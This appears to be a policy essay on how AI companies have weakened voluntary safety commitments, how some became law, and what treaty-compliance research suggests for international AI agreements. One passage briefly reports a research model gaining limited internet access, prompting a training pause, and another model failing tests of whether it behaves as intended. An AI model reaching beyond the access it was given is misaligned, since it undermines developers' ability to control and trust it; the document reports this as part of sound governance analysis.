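Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks and found weaker commitments in both. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in much of the text. Google DeepMind had listed doubling the recent pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous capability, but the next version of its framework referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company gave a clear reason for the changes.

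The new Google DeepMind version also let the company justify a release by arguing that it added little to the risk that competitors' models already posed. Several frameworks have such a clause. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic had a similar clause and promised to press the US government to regulate if it used the clause.

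Such clauses can lower the safety standard for all developers even when each one follows its own framework. Suppose that one developer releases a model that gives novices some help with making a pathogen. A second developer can now release a similar model because it adds little risk, and a third can justify doing the same even more easily. The Frontier Model Forum defends these clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage whenever competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, and it is also the standard argument for a rule that binds all companies at once.

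Anthropic made the largest change and gave the longest explanation for it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits to staying in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

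The main reason it gives is that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026), in the announcement, adds that the risk was hard to measure. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic also doubted that it could reach the highest levels of security without help from governments.

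In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard its revision of the policy as a broken commitment. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so revising it did not break the policy's own rules. The revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise that companies would stop at their own thresholds, which made no exception for what rivals might do.

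Still, Anthropic says that the policy, while it lasted, pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it concerns the policy's effectiveness, which the compliance scores cannot measure. Version 3.0 shifts Anthropic's promises from action towards disclosure, adding detailed risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions since February, so a rival deciding whether to hold back because Anthropic has promised to would have to keep checking which version applied.

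### Pauses without a promise

In the second half of 2026, two of the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause did pause. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It gave up the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

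Anthropic followed on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

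These steps were costly, and they count against the view that competition makes any restraint by a single company impossible, but they were also short. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) gives a model-based estimate that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI was selling a successor to the shelved model in November.

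The pauses do not show that the earlier promises worked, either. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that a published threshold forced them to stop, and each company chose when its own pause would end. Anthropic declined in February to commit to pausing alone, then delayed a training run alone in November. These decisions are consistent, because a company can be willing to pause once, at a time it chooses, without being willing to bind itself to pause every time. But rivals and governments cannot plan around restraint that nobody has promised.

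In the United States, AI companies that want to promise one another restraint face antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026).

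Even if the suit fails, it makes conditional promises harder to use. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs some assurance that they will, and its lawyers will now advise against asking them, which is the most direct way to get it. A legal duty avoids this problem because companies can each obey the same law without making an agreement with one another.

### From promise to law

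Some of the promises have become legal duties in the EU, California and New York. All three use training compute to help decide which models or developers their laws cover.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
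| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

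The EU is only a partial example of a voluntary promise becoming law, because its negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The company frameworks came in through the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is more precise than what most companies had volunteered.

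California adopted the Seoul idea more directly. Under SB 53 a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies choose their own thresholds, but the state can enforce what they write. This would have changed the Gemini dispute, because a prosecutor could have asked a court whether Google had done what it had written. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are also harder to prove when a framework is full of terms like "may" and "as appropriate", so the law gives companies an incentive to write cautiously.

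In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with Californian and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework defines the risks it covers by reference to those two laws. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance document for these laws and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A court might still hold a company to both documents, but the arrangement suggests that the companies mean to keep their more ambitious promises in documents they can revise freely.

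### Wildeford's case for starting soft

Wildeford argued in February 2025 that voluntary commitments are a normal stage on the way to law. In aviation, airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and regulators later built formal rules on them. In his account, companies first write their own policies, governments then set broad goals without legal force, and the practices that prove workable become industry custom. If custom is not enough, legislators can write it into law without having to guess which rules will work. Even before that, custom has some legal force, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent will look at what similar companies do.

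He raised serious objections to his own case. Companies can abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Competition gives each company a reason to skimp on safety, even if all would prefer that nobody did. Aviation had decades to learn from its accidents, but AI may change too fast for that, and the worst accidents might be impossible to recover from.

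Binding rules have so far come faster than he feared. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and California's law took effect 28 months later. Both GovAI and Anthropic describe the company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. California probably could not have required every large developer to publish and follow a framework if no developer had ever written one.

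But the promises that became law were mostly the procedural ones, to write a framework, publish it, follow it and report accidents. The promise to stop has fared worse. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left that out. The EU's Code comes closest to including a promise to stop, since its signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Meanwhile, the four leading American developers were loosening their own pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This also weakens Wildeford's argument from negligence law, because a court would consult industry custom, which becomes less strict if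 every developer relaxes its safeguards.

So his sequence holds for duties that companies found easy to keep but fails for the one that would burden them most. Governments would have to legislate that duty without waiting for custom to form. Even where the sequence holds, none of the resulting laws is a promise to another government. The EU and the two states can regulate foreign developers that do business there, but California could repeal SB 53 next year, and no other country would have grounds to complain.

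## Why governments keep agreements, and what the statistics show

A treaty would give other countries grounds to complain if a government dropped its rules on frontier AI, but no world police force would act on the complaint. Even so, governments appear to keep most of their treaties. In an often-repeated remark, the legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes reply in *On Compliance* (1993) that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for this, and that it is hard to see how anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the peaceful border against the invasions. The claim that states keep promises only when it suits them is just as hard to test, because an observer can nearly always find some interest that a decision served.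 It is more useful to ask what makes a government more or less likely to keep a particular promise.

### Managing breaches or punishing them

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply, and they give reasons why this is plausible. Officials don't have time to reconsider every rule, so they follow the existing ones unless something important changes. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, often over many years, and need not join treaties that don't suit them. Most people in government also think they ought to obey the law. Robert Keohane, one of the scholars behind the three-property scheme, surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

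If deliberate cheating is rare, most breaches need another explanation. Some come from ambiguity. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking arms control treaties year after year, but a neutral observer could have argued either side of every charge except the one about a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Other breaches happen because governments are unable to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, mostly because developing countries lacked the necessary expertise. When a treaty requires changes to a whole economy, a government may look like a violator for several years even though it is on course to comply.

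Punishment does little to address these causes. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling what a text means, money and technical help for states that need it, and enough openness that others can see what each state is doing. A government whose conduct looks suspect then has to explain itself. As the other parties answer each excuse, it must either comply or openly defy the rule, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach and agreed to dismantle it.

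This approach would suit some commitments on frontier AI. If a country promises to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, but its institute has nobody who can run the tests, sanctions will not fix the staff shortage. But Chayes and Chayes also think that treaties can survive a good deal of non-compliance, as long as it stays at a level the parties find acceptable. That is reasonable for air pollution, where harm builds up gradually, but less so for a rule meant to prevent a single catastrophic release. Chayes and Chayes accept that the tolerable level falls as the stakes rise.

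Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally good but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare scholars like Chayes and Chayes, whom they call the managerial school, to a school board member checking whether budget cuts have harmed local orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep violating. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that the treaties require little.

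To show why deeper treaties need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its promise. The other country can punish a breach by returning to high tariffs for a number of periods. For a 5% cut, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even if the punishment never ends, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. This limit depends on the model's assumptions, including that each country values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now, but the link between depth and punishment does not depend on the exact numbers.

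Much of the record that Downs and colleagues review fits the model. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides already planned. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made much deeper commitments. Under the old trade rules, a country accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, but the agreement that founded the WTO removed that veto. Some breaches were also plainly deliberate, rather than the result of confusion or incapacity. Japan often secretly broke the rules of the naval treaty of the early 1920s, and one of its cruisers was 20% larger than it had announced.

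The theory has trouble explaining the deep arms cuts that Washington and Moscow agreed on as the Cold War ended, because those agreements had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the cuts may not have been as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but their answer shows how much the theory relies on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they object that nobody knows how to use those forces as a policy.

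Both schools cite the rules against oil pollution from tankers as a success. Limits on discharges at sea had little effect for decades, but compliance was almost perfect with rules agreed in 1978 that required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily officials could check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance probably depended on both easy inspection and the threat of detention.

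Which theory applies depends largely on whether a government would gain by cheating. If countries agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents, nobody gains much by using a different one, and a government that falls behind probably needs help. But a country that secretly ignores a limit on training could get ahead of its rivals, and technical assistance would not remove that temptation. The managerial explanations do not always fit even environmental treaties, for which they seem best suited. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had a clear text and gave its parties enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better than others.

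### Gains, losses and the chance of exposure

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, in *How International Law Works* (2008), explains compliance by the losses that a violator can expect. Its reputation suffers, so other states want more assurance before they deal with it again. The other parties may stop keeping their side of the bargain, which is reciprocity. They may also retaliate, meaning that they punish the violator at some cost to themselves. A simple version of this account says that a government keeps a promise when

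B < p × L

Here B is what the government would gain by breaking the promise, p is the chance that others establish that it broke the promise, and L is its total loss from damage to its reputation, reciprocity and retaliation.

Suppose a government has promised 30 days of testing before each release and is tempted to let its leading developer skip the testing. The numbers below are invented.

| Form of the promise | B | p | L | p × L | Does it hold? |
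|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment, weak monitoring | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |
| Treaty, weak monitoring | 10 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | No |
| Political commitment, inspections | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Treaty, inspections | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | Yes |
| Deeper treaty, inspections | 20 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | No |

Turning the political commitment into a treaty increases the loss by half, but the expected loss is still slightly smaller than the gain from cheating. Inspections double the chance of exposure, which is enough to deter cheating even without a legal duty. The last row shows the case that worries Downs and colleagues, in which a deeper promise makes cheating more tempting and the same arrangements are no longer enough.

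The example does not prove that inspections work better than law. If weak monitoring had given a p of 0.4, legal form alone would have deterred cheating, by raising the expected loss from 8 to 12. But there are limits to how far a high p can make up for a low L, or the reverse. Since p cannot exceed 1, even perfect inspection fails to deter cheating when the gain from it exceeds L. If p is close to zero, even a very large penalty hardly deters anyone.

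Obligation, one of the three properties of a binding commitment, mainly raises L, because a government usually loses more by breaking a legal duty than by breaking a political promise. Precision mainly raises p, because a breach of an exact rule is easier to establish. But precision can also create loopholes, as Chayes and Chayes point out in comparing detailed treaties to the American tax code. A government that finds a loophole can gain most of B without committing a breach.

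Delegation can affect both p and L. Inspectors make it more likely that someone discovers a breach, and a tribunal can confirm a suspected one. If the tribunal can also authorise sanctions, L rises too. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that scholars have long treated information about compliance as a central service of international institutions, but have done little to specify how institutions provide it. Some treaty bodies gather this information themselves. In the nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections.

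The parts of L also work differently. Reciprocity is a natural threat between two countries, but in a large group, a state that stops complying in response to a breach also harms every party that kept its word. Retaliation can target the violator, but it also hurts the state that imposes it. In at least one field, there is some evidence that reputation matters more than coercion. *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) examined cases in which the United States tied trade benefits to workers' rights. The best predictor of success was whether the country was a political ally of the United States, judged by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly. Scholars had assumed that pressure works best on countries that depend heavily on the trade benefits.

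If that result carries over to AI, it is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. Neither country has much standing with the other to lose, so L would have to come more from reciprocity, retaliation, or the opinion of third countries that both want to influence.

The formula treats a government as one calculating actor, although political leaders often gain from a breach that harms most of their citizens. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements low because each expects to need a breach at some point, for instance in a recession. The formula also leaves out governments that want to comply but can't, and officials who follow a rule from habit or a sense of duty. Nor does it account for timing. A loss that arrives two years after the breach will deter less than an immediate one, especially if the government expects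 to be permanently ahead by then.

False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If inspections wrongly accuse honest governments with probability q, complying no longer guarantees that a government avoids the loss L, and the condition becomes B < (p − q) × L. If inspections catch 60% of cheats but wrongly accuse 20% of honest governments, and L is 20, the right-hand side is 8, so the promise that held in the third row of the table now fails. Inspections for frontier AI would therefore have to avoid false accusations as well as catch cheats.

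### What 224 studies found

Whether treaties change anything is partly a statistical question, and many studies have addressed it. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a synthesis of this research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched for every quantitative evaluation of treaties among more than two countries, found 224, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its statistical uncertainty.

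*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently made measurable progress towards their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies associating it with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

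For the treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. According to an interview about the study in Nautilus, enforcement meant that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body.

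This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. The incentive formula suggests why transparency alone might do so little. If a government loses only 5 from exposure and gains 10 from cheating, even certain exposure will not stop it. The category may also be too broad to show much about inspections, because a government's report on itself and an inspector's surprise visit both provide information but raise p by very different amounts.

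Poirier and Hoffman go further and advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement. The evidence does not fully support advice this firm. Governments do not add enforcement clauses at random, and may add them when they already intend to make a treaty work, in which case the clause is partly a sign of that intention. A field with no measurable effect may also contain treaties that work but that nobody has studied well, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. Finally, a very large study of a small effect can have a higher Z-statistic than a small study of a large one, so the Z-statistic is better evidence of whether treaties have an effect than of how big the effect is.

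The synthesis's most important limit for frontier AI is that it covers only agreements among more than two countries. It therefore leaves out the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China.

Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to have larger effects. According to the interview in Nautilus, groups of fewer than about five countries did better, possibly because their members are more like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. Larger groups may also weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern only suggestive, but it counts against the hope that a universal treaty would also be demanding.

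The synthesis also found that treaties had larger effects when researchers measured them from the time of signing. Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. He concludes that treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than by imposing legal duties. Another explanation is that governments planning to ratify change their conduct first and ratify once they can comply. Their conduct would then hardly change when the duty began, even if the prospect of that duty had caused the whole earlier change.

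### Article VIII and the selection effect

A long-running dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from governments' reasons for joining it. The article forbids governments to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members may delay accepting this duty, so for decades it bound some governments and not others. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted the duty were less likely to impose restrictions. She attributes this to reputation. Governments were more likely to accept the duty and comply with it when other countries in their region did the same.

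But Article VIII could appear to work even if it had no effect. Suppose 50 governments have plenty of foreign currency and 50 are short of it (these numbers are also invented). Forty of the well-supplied governments accept Article VIII, and so do ten of the others. Payments are restricted by 10% of the well-supplied governments and 60% of the others, whether or not they have accepted it.

Of the 50 governments that accepted Article VIII, 10 (20%) restrict payments, including 4 that are well supplied with currency and 6 that are short of it. Of the 50 that did not accept, 25 (50%) restrict payments, including 1 that is well supplied and 24 that are short. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that Article VIII reduced restrictions by 30 percentage points, although it changed nobody's conduct. This is the selection effect that Wang and colleagues suspected among the first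 companies to sign the White House promises.

A researcher who knows how much currency each government holds can remove the error by comparing governments with similar holdings. Hidden reasons for joining are harder to correct for. A finance minister may be privately determined to keep payments free, and so accept Article VIII and impose no restrictions, while a researcher sees only the acceptance and the good conduct. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argues that studies of compliance have to control for such unobserved causes. Ordinary regression can't do this, because it adjusts only for what the researcher has measured. She used a statistical method that allows the hidden causes of joining to influence later conduct. With that correction, the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments and mostly screened them, separating those that would have behaved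 well anyway from the rest.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that selection bias is a real problem, but point out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not show that the law had no effect. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed, and argue that the choice of statistical model explains more of the disagreement than selection does. When they matched governments that had accepted Article VIII with similar ones that had not, they again found a substantial effect, close to the original estimate.

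Some of Article VIII's apparent effect is probably screening, but nobody has shown convincingly how much. Matching makes governments similar only in the ways that researchers have measured, so it cannot rule out unmeasured influences such as a determined finance minister. Von Stein's method can allow for these influences, but only by making assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data.

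Screening has some value of its own, because a government deciding whether to restrain its AI developers wants to know which rivals will do the same. A treaty could help identify them, but only if joining is harder for governments that plan to cheat. Requiring members to accept inspectors would meet that condition, since a government with a secret training programme has more to fear from inspections. Signing a vague declaration is about equally easy for honest and dishonest governments, so a signature reveals little about whether a government will comply.

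### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

Studies like these need many countries, years of data and a measurable outcome, and frontier AI offers little of this. Only a few countries have leading developers, and those countries have no record yet of binding duties to each other that researchers could study. The worst harms may never have happened before, so researchers would have to measure something else, such as how many models a government tested before release. Such substitutes can be misleading. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the international whaling convention kept fully within their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

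An average across older treaties also cannot give the probability that a particular AI treaty would work, because it mixes agreements with very different temptations to cheat. In AI, the temptation may also change faster than it did in most of the fields those treaties covered. If a new training method made a secret run much cheaper, or its results much more valuable, B could rise and p could fall within a year of signing. States might then stop complying with a treaty they had kept until then, even if its text stayed the same.

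Before negotiating an agreement on testing, governments could publish how many days their institutes already get with each new model and which tests they run. Without that baseline, nobody could later tell whether the agreement had lengthened testing or only described what developers were already doing.

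## What legal obligation adds

Studies that pool many treaties cannot show what legal force does by itself, because treaties differ from political commitments in other ways too. Raustiala notes in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that agreements vary in legal form, in how much they demand and in whether anyone reviews compliance. A demanding treaty with inspectors may work only because of the inspectors. The most useful cases are those where legal force and these other features do not occur together, such as a detailed, inspected promise with no legal force, or a treaty whose inspections have stopped.

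### How law could change what governments do

A leader can make a political commitment alone, but a treaty usually needs a legislature's approval. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. (Presidents can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but on fewer subjects.) *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) suggests that other governments may learn more about American support for an agreement from an open debate and a vote than from an official's word. But presidents now seldom seek the Senate's consent. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and Barack Obama's about five. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".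 A president who avoids the Senate may therefore still be sincere about the commitment.

Binding form also matters in court, where nobody can enforce a non-binding agreement. The US Federal Aviation Administration insists on binding form whenever an agreement involves transferring money or staff, partly so that it can recover its costs. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists the use of domestic courts among negotiators' reasons for preferring a treaty. But a legislature can also write a non-binding commitment into domestic law, as Congress did with the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which implements an international scheme against diamonds that finance wars. Victor (1997), in *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*, observes that binding agreements are widely assumed to enter domestic law more easily than non-binding ones, but that nobody had compared the two. He adds that campaigners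 can work without a treaty. Many of Greenpeace's actions against whaling and North Sea dumping concerned breaches of an informal norm.

Legal form may also put more of a government's reputation at stake, which raises L, the incentive formula's term for the loss from a breach. But Guzman points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that whatever makes a promise more credible also increases the parties' combined loss from a breach. A damaged reputation, unlike a fine, compensates no one. Two governments that expect to break a rule occasionally may therefore reasonably leave it non-binding.

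Finally, a legally binding promise may be more likely to survive a change of leader, because international law restricts how a state may leave a treaty but not how it may drop a political commitment.

### What American officials use law for

Bradley and colleagues collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements that American agencies had made with foreign governments since 1989. They had to sue three departments to get some of these documents. Even this incomplete collection was beginning to outnumber the binding agreements of the same period. The study does not measure whether governments kept these promises, but its interviews show what officials think legal form is good for.

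Officials were content with non-binding texts when both sides wanted the same thing, or when they doubted their own ability to deliver. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements because Congress might cut the agency's funding. A Justice Department official described them as "trust-building exercises" with countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials cared more about binding form when they worried that the other side would not perform. A binding agreement also makes more sense when one side has to act first, for instance by paying a large sum before the other side starts work, than when two governments swap research results and each can stop as soon as the other does.

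The same distinction applies to AI. Two testing institutes that exchange methods every month don't need a treaty, because neither can lose more than a month's work. A country has much more reason to want a legal claim if it acts first, for example by halting a training run in return for its rival's promise to halt one next quarter.

The study also suggests caution in inferring legal intent from verbs. Of the formal non-binding agreements, 45% used "shall" and 69% used "will", although the State Department advises against both. Even among agreements that were explicitly non-binding, 31% used "shall".

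Non-binding agreements can also stay secret. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on cybersecurity. Each government announced it in its own words, and the text was still undisclosed when Bradley and colleagues wrote. The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in September 2026 in much the same way. Since 2023 American law has required the executive branch to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress, but it exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which might well run a channel for AI incidents.

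### Nuclear promises with and without treaties

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment with more exact terms than most treaties. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to enrich it no further than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%) and to use only about 5,000 centrifuges to do so. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Until the United States left the deal in 2018, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment site, reported every quarter that Iran was keeping to the central limits. The lapses were small. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and then shipped the excess abroad.

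So Iran complied without a legal duty to keep the deal's limits, because it wanted the sanctions lifted and had little chance of cheating undetected. The deal was weak on the American side. Obama had made it without the approval of Congress, where majorities in both houses opposed it, and had lifted American sanctions with waiver powers the president already held. Donald Trump could use the same powers to bring the sanctions back, and in May 2018 he announced that he would. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

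A treaty might not have survived either. Presidents took the United States out of two ratified arms control treaties with Moscow, in 2002 and 2019, without a vote in Congress. The realistic alternative to the deal was also not a treaty but no deal at all, because it could not win a simple majority, let alone the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty requires.

Iran did find a legal remedy in an unrelated treaty, a 1955 pact of friendship with the United States. It sued at the International Court of Justice, which in October 2018 issued a binding order that the United States not let sanctions block food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty, and Iran did not get the trade it had bargained for.

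The deal is an imperfect example of a nonbinding commitment, because the inspectors relied partly on a safeguards agreement that did bind Iran, and the UN Security Council incorporated the deal into a resolution. Law may therefore have supported the inspections even though it did not keep the parties in the deal.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were arms reductions that Washington and Moscow promised without a treaty, and neither side could inspect the other. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. In July 1992 Bush announced that the American withdrawals were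 complete. The START I treaty on long-range weapons, by contrast, took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994.

Both sides wanted these cuts because the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small, portable warheads were scattered across republics that would soon be separate countries. A treaty would have delayed the withdrawals and, since neither side had much reason to cheat, probably added little to them. The lack of a treaty mattered in 2004, when an American official complained that Russia had not completed its cuts and Moscow replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill and not obligations. Other governments still have no reliable count of the weapons Russia kept.

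Russia's leaders have sometimes cared more about legal form. When President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on long-range warheads, Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed, as Bradley and colleagues recount. The resulting treaty, in force from 2003, had no inspections of its own, so Putin evidently thought legal force was worth having even without them.

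Twenty years later Putin suspended a far better designed treaty. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the numerical limits but, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, stopped carrying out the treaty's verification provisions. The United States called the suspension unlawful and responded by withholding its own data, which it described as a lawful countermeasure, but inspections did not resume.

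For its last three years, New START was still legally binding but worked much like a political commitment. The limits mostly held, as far as anyone could tell. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American government's judgment, in its 2024 compliance report, that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of that year. The government could not be sure because Russia had stopped the inspections and data exchanges that would have settled the question.

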